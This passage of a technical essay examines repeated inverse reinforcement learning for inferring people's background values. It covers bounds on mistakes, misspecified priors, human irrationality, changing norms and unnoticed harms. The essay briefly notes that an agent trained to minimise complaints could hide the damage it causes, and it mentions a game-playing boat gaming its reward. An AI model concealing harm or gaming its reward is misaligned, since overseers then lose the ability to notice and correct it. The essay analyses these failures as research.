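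The saving is even larger if the tolerance is 0.1 in the person's own units. The NIPS paper's scaling divides the tolerance by the number of features, so going from ten features to three lowers the centroid limit from 131 to 31. But the agent has to know which three matter. If it knows that seven of the ten don't matter but not which seven, the possible rewards no longer form a convex set, so Grünbaum's theorem about cuts through the centroid doesn't apply.

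### When the prior set is wrong

In the car park, the background reward favours space B by 0.4. Suppose the agent's prior set allows at most 0.2, and a task favours A by 0.25. The agent parks in A, the person loses 0.15, and the agent gets a demonstration. Its guess still can't rise above 0.2, so it parks in A again whenever the task comes back, and there is no limit to the number of surprises.

The proof of Theorem 2 fails here because it relies on a small cube of values around $\theta^*$ that no cut can remove. When $\theta^*$ lies outside the prior set, the set may contain no such cube, so the cuts can shrink it towards nothing.

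An agent can detect the mistake. In the example, the surprise shows that the background reward favours B by more than 0.35, but no value in the prior set favours B by that much. More generally, if an agent causes more surprises than its limit allows, one of its assumptions must be false. It can then start again with the full range of −1 to 1.

With this fallback, a wrong prior set can cause only a limited number of surprises. An agent that wrongly narrows all ten ranges to a quarter detects the error by its 51st surprise at the latest and can then cause up to 80 more, or 131 in total. By these worst-case limits, the narrow ranges are worth trying if the agent is at least 63 per cent sure of them. For the list of three concerns, 31 per cent is enough, because a wrong list shows up after 25 surprises. This calculation treats all surprises as equally bad, but they are worse if the missing concern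 is about pedestrians.

Small errors in the prior set do less damage. If the set contains a value within $\delta$ of $\theta^*$ in every entry, replacing $\theta^*$ with that value changes any comparison between two policies by at most $2\delta$. The proof therefore still works with $\varepsilon-2\delta$ in place of $\varepsilon$. With $\delta = 0.02$, the limit for the quarter ranges rises from 50 to 61. When $\delta$ is $\varepsilon/2$ or more, the proof gives no limit.

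### Rewards from earlier tasks

An agent that has already seen people carry out many tasks can look for what their rewards have in common. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, start from an idea very close to the background reward. They assume that a person has a baseline reward $r_b$ for each state and changes it as little as possible to suit each task. From recordings $\zeta_i$ of $N$ tasks, the agent estimates the baseline and all the task rewards together:

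$$\min_{r_b,\,r_1,\dots,r_N}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[-\log P(\zeta_i\mid r_i)+D(r_i,r_b)\Big].$$

The first term asks each reward to explain its own recordings, and $D$ penalises departures from the baseline.

They tested several versions of $D$ on ten simulated hilly landscapes, where a traveller heads for a different goal in each task but the penalty for crossing the ground stays the same. With up to 16 tasks and ten trajectories per task, sharing a baseline made the learned rewards much more accurate than learning each task alone. The Huber loss did best on average. It penalises small differences by their square and large ones only in proportion to their size, which suits tasks that differ greatly in a few states, such as the goal, and hardly at all elsewhere. A version that used the standard deviation of the differences, and so ignored any constant difference, did about as well as Euclidean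 distance, while one that used entropy did very badly.

The method did much worse with real patients. Li and Burdick applied it to patients with spinal cord injuries who leaned in directions that a physician called out while a plate measured their balance. The correlation between the learned reward and the ideal one ranged from −0.39 to 0.50, depending on the session and the direction. The model had 80,000 states, so each recording covered very few of them.

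Unlike an agent in the repeated setting, this agent doesn't know the task rewards, and only the penalty $D$ determines what belongs to the baseline. If the person wanted to park near the door in every recorded task, the agent would treat that preference as part of the baseline.

Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2022), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper they first presented in 2018, let tasks arrive one at a time. Their agent keeps a table $L$ of reward components and describes each task's weights as a combination of a few of them, $Ls$. For each new task:

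1. The agent fits weights $\alpha$ to that task's demonstrations alone.
2. It works out a matrix $H$ that measures how precisely the demonstrations determine the weights in each direction.
3. It finds the $s$ that minimises $(\alpha-Ls)^\top H(\alpha-Ls)+\mu\lVert s\rVert_1$, where the last term favours combinations of few components.
4. It adjusts $L$ to fit all the tasks so far.

One test used a 32-by-32 grid with coloured objects, where each of 100 tasks gave two to four colours their own rewards or penalties. The other used 100 simulated drivers with different preferences for lane and speed. The agent saw 32 trajectories per task in the grid and 256 on the road. After enough tasks, it learned more accurate rewards than the same method applied to each task separately. When it also recalculated $s$ for old tasks, it eventually did better than a stronger single-task method, and took 17 seconds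 per task in the grid where that method took 1,008. Its reward estimates for early tasks also improved as later tasks refined $L$.

The grid has 217 features, but a table of five components, one for each colour that matters, could describe every task. With a tolerance of 0.1 and weights on the same scale, this would lower the centroid limit from about 1,745 surprises to 40. The components the agent actually learned were less tidy, and one combined green and yellow objects.

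Mendez and colleagues give breaking a wine glass as an example of something undesirable in every task, but their model doesn't require any reward component to have the same weight in every task. If the demonstrations of a new task don't come near a glass, the penalty on $s$ pushes the weight of the component for breaking glasses towards zero, and the agent stops avoiding breaking them. A background reward, which is the same in every task, would still apply in full.

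The method in Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learns a starting point for a neural network that computes rewards from images. For each training task, the agent adjusts the starting weights $\omega$ slightly to fit some of the demonstrations and then checks how well the result explains the others:

$$\min_{\omega}\;\sum_i \mathcal L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\omega-\alpha\nabla\mathcal L_i^{\text{train}}(\omega)\big).$$

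The best $\omega$ is the one from which a few small steps lead to a good reward for any of the tasks. Rewards many steps away are harder to reach, so $\omega$ works like a prior, but it doesn't rule out any reward.

Xu and colleagues trained the network on 1,004 tasks in simulated houses, such as going to a cup or carrying it to the bedroom. They then gave it five demonstrations of each new task. In the same houses, the agent succeeded in 52.3 per cent of carrying tasks, compared with 42.4 per cent for a network that started from scratch. The figures for navigation tasks were 90.7 and 87.9 per cent. In new houses, the figures for carrying tasks were 56.3 and 48.1 per cent.

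The reported overall success rates, 77.3 per cent against 65.4 in the same houses and 82.6 against 76.5 in new ones, overstate the gain. If the mix of the two kinds of task was the same as for the other methods, the results would average about 72 per cent in the same houses and 80 in new ones.

Ordinary pre-training, which fits a single reward to all the training tasks, did worse than starting from scratch. In a simpler game world, starting from scratch caught up with the learned prior after about 20 demonstrations, so the prior helped mainly when demonstrations were scarce. The method also assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks.

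None of these methods needs to know the task rewards, so they can be used when only recordings are available. But the agent needs demonstrations of every new task before it can do the task reliably. Xu and colleagues' agent succeeded in only 21 per cent of new tasks before it had seen any demonstrations of them. In the repeated setting, the agent knows the task reward, so it can attempt a task immediately. The three methods also don't guarantee a limit on the number of mistakes.

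### The state in which people leave the world

A household robot can learn about people's preferences before anyone demonstrates a task. If an intact vase stands in the middle of a room where people have lived for years, they have presumably been walking around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) uses this kind of evidence to fill in what an instruction leaves out.

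Suppose somebody who doesn't care about the vase would knock it over on three trips out of ten, and somebody who does care never would. The chance that the first person leaves it standing after ten trips is $0.7^{10}$, or about 3 per cent. An intact vase is therefore about 35 times as likely if the person cares about it as if they don't.

The algorithm does this for all the features at once. It considers every way in which a person, whom the paper calls Alice, could have acted before the robot arrived, and adds up the probabilities of those that end in the observed state $s_0$:

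$$p(s_0\mid\theta)=\sum_{\text{past}} p(\text{past},\,s_0\mid\theta).$$

It then looks for the reward weights $\theta$ that make $s_0$ most probable. The robot acts on $\theta_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$, where $\theta_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward specified for its task. This is the same sum as in repeated inverse reinforcement learning, except that Shah and colleagues had to tune the weight $\lambda$.

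They compared the algorithm in small grid worlds with two simpler rules, one that penalises any change to the observed features and one that penalises making states unreachable. With all three, the robot avoided a vase that Alice had walked around. In a room with a moving toy train, the robot following the first rule broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In another test, the train needed a fresh battery to keep running, but the task reward didn't include this. One battery was already missing from the room and the train was running, so the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted it to run, and the robot put in the next battery, which it didn't do under either of the simpler rules.

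The robot broke the vase when the vase was far from any route that Alice would have taken. Alice would have left that vase intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot couldn't infer her preference from its condition. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it had to consider routes that passed the vase, and it then avoided the vase. An agent could fail in the same way with anything that people rarely have the chance to damage.

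The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been active. It learns little if it assumes too short a time, while too long a time still teaches it what to avoid but makes it underestimate how much she wants things done. For example, if Alice has just started and has picked two apples, she will seem not to care much for apples to a robot that assumes she has been active for 100 steps.

Shah and colleagues say it is unrealistic to assume that the robot knows the transition rules and that the features are written by hand. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner et al., 2021) replaced both the rules and the features with learned models, and reproduced particular movements of simulated bodies from a single state. This extends the idea beyond grid worlds, although copying a movement is a different problem from inferring what to leave alone.

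The robot knows its own task reward but doesn't know what Alice was trying to do, so $\theta_{\text{Alice}}$ contains her goals as well as her background concerns. In the apple test, where the specified reward was zero, the robot kept harvesting for her. She may not want this when she has asked for something else. Shah and colleagues suggest splitting her reward into a part for her task and a part that holds across tasks, and adding only the second to the robot's task reward. They mention the 2017 work on repeated inverse reinforcement learning as a model for asking her about conflicts. To separate the two parts, the robot would need evidence from several tasks or several people.

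### Instructions and language models

The NIPS paper assumes that the person can't communicate $\theta^*$ directly. This is plausible for the numerical values, since few people could put the harm of boxing in a neighbour at −0.4. But almost anyone can say "don't box people in", which gives the agent a concern and its sign. If the person picks out the three concerns that matter from a list of ten and gives the sign of each, the centroid limit falls from 80 surprises to about 20.

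A person may not have to state their concerns. Language models have learned a lot from text about what people object to, and developers write rules for how the models should behave. An agent could use either source to narrow its prior set.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide which features matter. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. The language model receives a demonstration and the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", then marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. For this instruction, it should mark only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop as relevant.

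The simplest way to use these marks would be to delete the irrelevant numbers. But if the language model marked the laptop's position as irrelevant by mistake, no demonstration could bring it back, just as no demonstration can add a value to the prior set. Hwang and colleagues instead add a penalty during training:

$$\sum_{s}\sum_{j}(1-m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)}\mid\ell)-r(s\mid\ell)\,\big| .$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if the $j$-th number is relevant and 0 if it isn't, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with random noise added to the $j$-th number. The penalty discourages the reward from depending on numbers marked as irrelevant, but strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh it.

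The demonstrations also help with vague instructions. If the person says only "Stay away", a second language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. When the demonstration bends away from the table, the model can complete the instruction as "Stay away from the table". If several completions fit, the agent trains on all of them, which may include some the person didn't mean.

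Hwang and colleagues report results up to 15 per cent better than those of earlier methods that learn rewards from language and demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data, in simulation and on a real robot arm. The simulated people had 242 possible combinations of preferences about five features, but each preference was for, against or indifferent, and all of a person's concerns were equally strong. These tests therefore couldn't show whether the robot would learn how to trade one concern against another, or against a task reward.

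A language model can also write the reward itself. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), the model proposes reward functions as code, and an evolutionary search keeps improving the ones that best explain an expert's trajectories. The method learned accurate rewards for simulated bodies, for following instructions in a grid world and for using Android phone apps, including cases with several tasks. It is useful for an agent with a background reward mainly because people can read the code. Someone who notices that the code has no term for pedestrians can add one before the agent drives anywhere, instead of waiting for a surprise to reveal that the prior set was wrong.

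Inverse reinforcement learning can also be applied to language models. Developers often train these models on human feedback, and the resulting reward is hard to inspect. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests that inverse reinforcement learning could help reconstruct the objectives behind it. In principle, an agent could run the binary search of Theorem 1 on a language model by describing a series of car parks with different task rewards and recording where the model would park. The agent could collect these answers without surprising the person. However, the answers would reflect the model's training, and the person might care more or less about neighbours than they suggest. It would be safer for the agent to centre its prior set on the answers and leave a wide margin around them.

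Written rules are most useful for situations that demonstrations rarely contain. A rule about vases applies to the one in the far corner, which Shah and colleagues' robot broke. But a rule such as "don't box people in" sounds absolute and usually leaves out how strong the concern is. The agent can learn that strength from the person's behaviour. An agent that took the rule as a strict limit would park in B even on the wet day, at a loss of 0.2, which would surprise the person even though the agent had followed their rule.

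## Testing the assumptions

With ten concerns to learn and a tolerance of 0.1, an agent that uses the centroid method surprises the person at most 80 times, whatever tasks arrive. To get from that theorem to the claim that the agent is safe, one has to accept seven premises:

1. The agent knows the task reward, and that reward is what the person wants from the task.
2. The person's other concerns add to the task reward on one scale.
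3. The person acts optimally for the sum.
4. There is only one person, and their concerns never change.
5. The states record everything the person cares about.
6. The person notices whenever the agent falls seriously short.
7. The person can afford the surprises.

The theorem depends on premises 1 to 6. Without premise 7, even a small number of surprises could be too many.

### Badly written task rewards

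Designers often write rewards that lead to behaviour they didn't want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a racing game in which the boat circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. In the repeated setting, a bad task reward can also lead the agent to wrong conclusions about the person.

Suppose the agent estimates that the background reward favours space B by 0.5, when the true figure is 0.4. The day is wet, so the written task reward favours A by 0.6, and the agent parks in A. But the door next to A is locked, which makes A worthless for the task, and nobody has updated the written reward. The person is surprised and shows B. The agent assumes the written reward is correct and discards every background reward that favours B by less than 0.5, including the true one.

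Small errors in the written reward have little effect, for the same reason as small errors in the prior set. If the written reward is off by at most 0.02 in every state, the limit on surprises rises from 80 to 91.

Once the errors exceed 0.05, half the tolerance, there is no limit on the number of mistakes, even for an agent that knows $\theta^*$ perfectly. Suppose two spaces look equally good, but one is 0.06 better than the agent thinks and the other is 0.06 worse. The agent has an even chance of losing 0.12, which is more than the tolerance of 0.1. If the errors change from task to task, the agent can't use what it learns in one task to correct for them in the next. An error that is the same in every task is harmless by comparison. If designers always overrate A by 0.1, the agent learns a background reward for A that is 0.1 too low, so the total reward is correct.

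Inverse reward design, which treats the written reward only as evidence, is meant for such errors. A designer, Alice, writes weights $\tilde w$ after thinking about a training environment $\tilde M$. The true weights are $w^*$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^*\cdot\tilde\phi\big).$$

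Here $\tilde\phi$ holds the average feature totals when a robot follows $\tilde w$ in the training environment, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer $w^*$. The exact calculation requires solving a planning problem for every reward she might have written. As an approximation, the robot can pretend it has seen $\beta$ demonstrations with the totals $\tilde\phi$ and do ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

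In their test, the training maps contained dirt and grass, and 5 per cent of the later maps was lava. Every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour in training, so the robot remains uncertain about that weight. It then samples several possible weight vectors $w_i$ and plans for the worst of them at each step, choosing the path with the largest

$$\sum_t\min_i\,w_i\cdot\phi(s_t).$$

This kind of planning needs a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which path looks safest. Measuring features relative to the behaviour in training worked best. When the robot had a feature for lava, it reliably avoided lava, while a robot that optimised Alice's reward as written was liable to drive through it.

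The robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as carefully. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will have to ask the designer follow-up questions. An agent in the repeated setting could do this too, whenever a task contained something missing from the designer's tests. Unlike Amin, Jiang and Singh's agent, it would still have to work out whether each surprise came from a badly written task reward or from a background concern.

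### Every norm has a price

Suppose a task offers a reward of 3 for running a red light and 0 for waiting. The model limits background rewards to between −1 and 1, so running the light is worth at least 2 in total and waiting is worth at most 1. Anyone who fits the model would therefore run the light. In general, a task reward that favours one policy by more than 2 overrides any concern.

In the model, a large enough task reward can outweigh any norm. This is right for some norms. An ambulance driver with a dying patient, for example, should go through a red light. But many people would not knowingly run over a pedestrian for any parking space, and the model can't describe those people.

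A designer can allow for very strong concerns by letting each entry of $\theta^*$ lie anywhere between −100 and 100, which raises the centroid limit only from 80 surprises to 180. A large enough task reward would still outweigh these concerns, though. A person who refuses a task reward of 3 might accept 300, and no finite number of refusals can prove that they would refuse every amount.

The designer could limit the task rewards instead. Suppose they all lie between 0 and 0.5, and running a red light has a background reward of −1. The driver can still run the light, because doing so takes one step, while the driver collects the destination's reward on every step that follows. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward of 0.5 at the destination, running the light is worth $-0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.35$ and waiting for four steps before driving on is worth $0.9^4\times0.5=0.33$, so the driver runs the light.

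To prevent this, the state has to record that the driver has run a light, so that the −1 applies at every later step. Running the light is then worth −0.55, and task rewards that span less than 1 can never outweigh the concern. The record adds only one feature to the state.

A constraint has the same effect without requiring a limit on the task rewards, but it would also stop the ambulance. Somebody has to decide which norms a large enough task reward can override, and demonstrations alone aren't enough to decide this.

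### People who make mistakes

The proof of Theorem 2 compares the demonstration only with the policy that the agent proposed, so the demonstrator doesn't have to be perfect. The agent learns something true as long as the demonstration is better than that policy by more than $\varepsilon$ in the person's own reward. For example, a slightly careless driver can still teach an agent that has made a worse mistake.

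Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. An impatient driver might follow other cars too closely and, on reflection, wish they didn't. When the agent keeps a safe distance, the driver gets annoyed, takes over and demonstrates tailgating. The agent then infers that the driver cares little about safety.

*Human irrationality* (2021) measured the effect of such errors in random MDPs and in a simulated driving environment. Wrongly assuming that a person was noisily rational damaged the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who can see only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they don't see the one farther away. An agent that assumes they saw both concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the farther one.

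The agent may also be wrong about what the person could have done. If a van hides space B, the person may park in A even though they would rather not block the neighbour. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), such an error can in the worst case lead a robot to infer the opposite of the true reward. Some of these errors do less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure which options the person had could choose to err in the safer direction.

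### Telling values from errors

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether an agent could learn a person's values and mistakes together. They describe the person with a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases. The agent sees only the resulting policy, $p(R)$.

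Any reward can explain any policy if the planner is strange enough. The person might have no preferences and a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. They might want to do exactly what they do at every moment, or they might want the opposite and always choose the worst action.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out these strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that the strange explanations are about as simple as any explanation of the policy can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward hardly changes the length, so simplicity can't distinguish someone's values from their opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that a reasonable explanation is more complicated, because it has to include details such as why irrelevant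 numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

They present this as a third kind of unidentifiability, in addition to Amin and Singh's two, and note that watching the person in more tasks may not remove it. But an agent that knows the task rewards can rule out that the person always chooses the worst action. Such a person would park as far from the door as possible when the task rewarded parking near it, and the agent would notice.

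But task rewards can't distinguish a concern from a constant bias. Take any other background reward $\theta'$ and let $b=\theta^*-\theta'$. Suppose that the person's reward is really $\theta'$, but their planner is biased and treats every total reward $Y$ as if it were $Y+b$. Then

$$p'(\theta'+R)=p(\theta'+R+b)=p(\theta^*+R)$$

for every task reward $R$. The person may mind blocking the neighbour by 0.4, or they may not mind at all and have an irrational aversion to space A of the same size. They would park in the same places for the rest of their life.

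An agent that mistakes the bias for a concern will still park where the person would have parked. The mistake matters only when the person would want the agent to do better than they do, as the impatient driver might. To do better, the agent needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about reasonable behaviour that don't come from observation. People must share many of these, since they often agree about who is being irrational. One possible assumption is that a complaint made after calm reflection is better evidence than a habit.

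### How much small errors matter

Researchers can improve the model of the person by adding detail by hand or by learning it from data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines how much error they would have to remove. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies in the same order. They show that if the agent's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward can be at least 0.5 away from the true one, which means that the two are nearly unrelated. A slight error in the transition rules can have the same effect.

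Potential shaping explains the result for discount factors. A shaping reward computed with $\gamma=0.9$ from a potential of 100 on space A has no effect on behaviour if the true discount factor is also 0.9. If the true discount factor is 0.95, the same shaping reward works like an extra reward of −5 for every step in A, which is enough to outweigh any real preference.

In the repeated setting, the background reward depends only on the state and lies between −1 and 1, which rules out such a potential. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards in this kind of way might avoid part of the problem. The damage is then proportional to the error in the discount factor. If the total reward varies by at most 1 between states, an error of 0.01 in a discount factor of 0.9 changes the comparison between two policies by at most about 0.08. This uses up most of a tolerance of 0.1, but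 raises the limit on surprises only to 117.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for the usual models of noisy behaviour, two almost identical policies can come from very different rewards. This is partly because their measure of the distance between rewards ignores the size of a preference. If one person prefers A by 0.001 and another prefers B by 0.001, their rewards are as far apart as possible. Confusing the two would reduce the person's reward by only 0.001, which is too little to count as a surprise.

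Hong and Bhatia (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that a small bias in the model of the person can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if an adversary designs the bias. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. They checked their theory with simulated and human data.

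Skalse and Abate object that this work compares rewards entry by entry, which may not show how differently the rewards rank policies, and that it assumes a single reward fits the data best. Both objections are less serious in the repeated setting, because small errors in the entries of $\theta^*$ change comparisons between policies only slightly, and fixing the reference state leaves only one true $\theta^*$. Their remaining objection is that many of the results require strong log-concavity, a technical condition that nobody has shown usually holds.

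One error that Skalse and Abate consider harmless matters here. If the agent has the wrong value for $\lambda$, the amount of randomness in the person's choices, it infers a total reward on the wrong scale. The ranking of policies stays the same, but the agent has to subtract a known task reward from this total, so the scale affects its estimate of the person's concerns.

The driver with $\lambda=0.1$ chooses B about 7.4 times as often as A when the task favours A by 0.2, so the total reward favours B by 0.2 and the background reward favours B by 0.4. An agent that believes $\lambda=0.25$ would infer 0.5 for the total and 0.7 for the background. On the wet day it would park in B, and the driver would lose 0.2.

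A second task can reveal the mistake. The log odds of choosing B are 2 in the first task and −2 on the wet day, when A's task reward is 0.6 higher than B's. A change of 0.4 in the difference between the task rewards changed the log odds by 4, so $\lambda$ must be 0.1. This assumes that the driver's choices are equally random on both days.

### Learning from several imperfect people

Imperfect demonstrators can sometimes reveal more than a perfect one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) combines one optimal expert with others who fall short of optimal by at most a known amount. Suppose a driving instructor parks in space B when the task favours space A by 0.2. The background reward must then favour B by at least 0.2. Now suppose a learner driver parks in A, and the agent knows that the learner loses at most 0.3 by doing so. The background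 reward then can't favour B by more than 0.5, an upper limit that the instructor's choice alone couldn't provide.

Poiani and colleagues' method still needs an optimal instructor, whereas *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* needs only demonstrators who correctly declare a limit on how far they fall short of optimal. The agent keeps every reward under which no demonstrator exceeds their declared limit. If the demonstrators are varied enough, this set comes close to the set of rewards that a perfect demonstrator would have left possible, even if none of them is nearly optimal. The paper constructs cases where two standard methods keep making a substantial error while this one achieves an arbitrarily small error.

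The declared limits have to be true. If someone declared that the learner loses at most 0.1, the agent would conclude that the background reward favours B by no more than 0.3, and would rule out the true value. It is also unclear who could supply these limits, because anyone who knows how much the learner loses by parking in A must already know a good deal about $\theta^*$.

### Changing norms and disagreements

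Drivers keep left in Britain and right in France. A single $\theta^*$ can fit both only if the states include the country. If the agent then learns all ten concerns separately for each country, the limit rises from 80 surprises to 160. If only two concerns differ, the agent can share the other eight, which gives 12 unknown entries and a limit of 96.

Roles work the same way, since a surgeon may do things to a patient that a visitor may not. It is hard for the designer to know in advance which circumstances matter. If a norm depends on something missing from the states, the person's demonstrations will seem to contradict each other.

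People also change their minds. The agent can handle this by starting again after the 81st surprise, as it would with a wrong prior set. It restarts only if something has changed since it last began, so with $S$ changes there are at most $80(S+1)+S$ surprises in total. This is 161 for one change and 890 for ten. If the person keeps changing their mind, the surprises can continue indefinitely.

When two people share the agent, it may be unable to avoid surprising one of them in every task. Suppose a couple share a car, and the task reward is 0.2 higher for parking in A than in B. One partner's background reward is 0.4 higher for B, so they lose 0.2 overall if the agent parks in A. The other partner doesn't mind about the neighbour and loses 0.2 if it parks in B. If both judge every drive, the agent surprises one of them each time.

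If the agent knows which partner has asked for the drive, it can learn a separate background reward for each, again with a limit of 160. If it has to serve both at once, it could maximise the average of their rewards. But averaging needs a common unit, which the task reward provides only if both partners care equally about parking near the door.

The model includes the neighbour's interests only to the extent that the agent's user cares about them. If neither partner does, the agent can block the neighbour in every day without surprising either of them. A legal constraint could protect the neighbour, but it would have to come from outside the couple's demonstrations.

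### What the states leave out

Suppose a wheelchair ramp is beside space B on some days, and on those days the person parks elsewhere. If the states don't include the ramp, two tasks that look identical to the agent can lead to opposite demonstrations. The agent can detect that something is wrong, but it can't represent the cause.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a similar problem in a harder version of their lava experiment. The robot had no feature for lava and instead saw 50 numbers for each piece of ground, with typical values that depended on the terrain. The designer forgot that lava might exist and fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and the target.

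Many other rewards would have led to the same behaviour in training, and some of them gave lava a low value without having a specific feature for it. Planning for the worst case let the robot avoid lava almost as well as it had with a lava feature.

The robot did much worse when a classifier first labelled every piece of ground as dirt, grass or target. The classifier labelled some lava as "target", and the robot no longer had the information it needed to tell them apart. Giving an agent raw measurements is therefore safer than giving it a short list of categories.

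Raw measurements make learning slower in the repeated setting. With 50 numbers instead of ten features, the centroid limit rises from 80 surprises to 402, and to 828 if the tolerance is 0.1 in the person's own units. Raw measurements may also be unable to express the true reward. For example, a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values of each piece of ground probably couldn't express it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows true rewards of any form, as long as the agent can calculate which are probable.

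The two kinds of agent also differ in how they treat a state they know nothing about. In the repeated setting, the agent guesses 0 and treats the state as harmless. It could plan for the worst instead, but then the limit on surprises would no longer apply, because the proof of Theorem 2 assumes that the agent acts on the central guess.

### Harm that nobody notices

The NIPS paper defends the person's role in two ways. The person only has to say whether the agent's loss was too large, not how large it was. A suboptimal policy also arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person "fails to realize it".

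That is reasonable when the person has seen everything and doesn't object. But the agent might scrape the far side of a parked car, where the person can't see the damage but would certainly object if they knew about it. The loss in the formula depends on $\theta^*$, not on what the person sees.

The ellipsoid and centroid methods at least draw no false conclusion from this, because they change nothing when the person is silent. An agent that also treated silence as approval would conclude, after a few unseen scrapes, that scraping cars is acceptable. Training an agent directly to minimise the number of complaints would be worse still, since the agent could succeed by hiding the damage.

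If the person notices each serious loss with probability $q$, independently of the others, the agent will cause at most $80/q$ of them on average. If the person notices one in ten, that limit is 800. If they can never notice a certain kind of harm, there is no limit on how many times the agent can cause it.

Discounting may leave even a person who sees everything with no reason to object to a delayed harm. Suppose a harm with a background reward of −1 begins after 22 steps and lasts forever. When $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is $0.9^{22}$, or just under 0.1, which is too small to count as a surprise. When $\gamma=0.99$, the loss is 0.80. The limit in Theorem 2 doesn't depend on $\gamma$, so a designer could raise $\gamma$ to give delayed harms more weight.

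However, raising $\gamma$ makes brief harms count for less. Spending one step in the worst state instead of a neutral one lowers the value by at most 0.1 with the lower discount factor and 0.01 with the higher one. A person applying the definition would never call it a surprise. As with the red light, the state has to record the harm so that it keeps reducing the reward in later steps.

Checking also becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable. Suppose it finds a route that is better by the person's own standards, but they object because they don't understand why it is better. The agent then treats their inferior demonstration as the better choice, and may discard the true $\theta^*$.

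### One irreversible surprise

Under Theorem 2, a badly parked car and a dead pedestrian each count as one surprise. If every surprise had a 1 per cent chance of causing irreversible harm, the probability of at least one such harm would be 55 per cent after 80 surprises. It would be 18 per cent after 20 surprises, the limit for an agent that starts with a correct list of three concerns and their signs.

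Even if the agent ignored smaller losses and asked for a demonstration only after a loss of more than 1, the centroid limit would still allow 30 of these large losses. The model also has no lasting consequences from one task to the next. Every task has its own starting distribution, so a car that the agent wrecks in one task can be intact at the start of the next.

In the basic protocol, the agent proposes a policy before it acts, so the person can reject a dangerous proposal and lose only the time it takes to give a demonstration. For this to work, they have to foresee what the policy would do, including in situations that rarely arise. A good simulator would help, but only with the dangers it reproduces.

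In the trajectory protocol, the person objects after the agent has already acted. Each error is a single action, so the person could in principle approve every action before the agent takes it. They would then have to watch every step of every task, at least until the agent had learned enough, and they couldn't be sure when that had happened.
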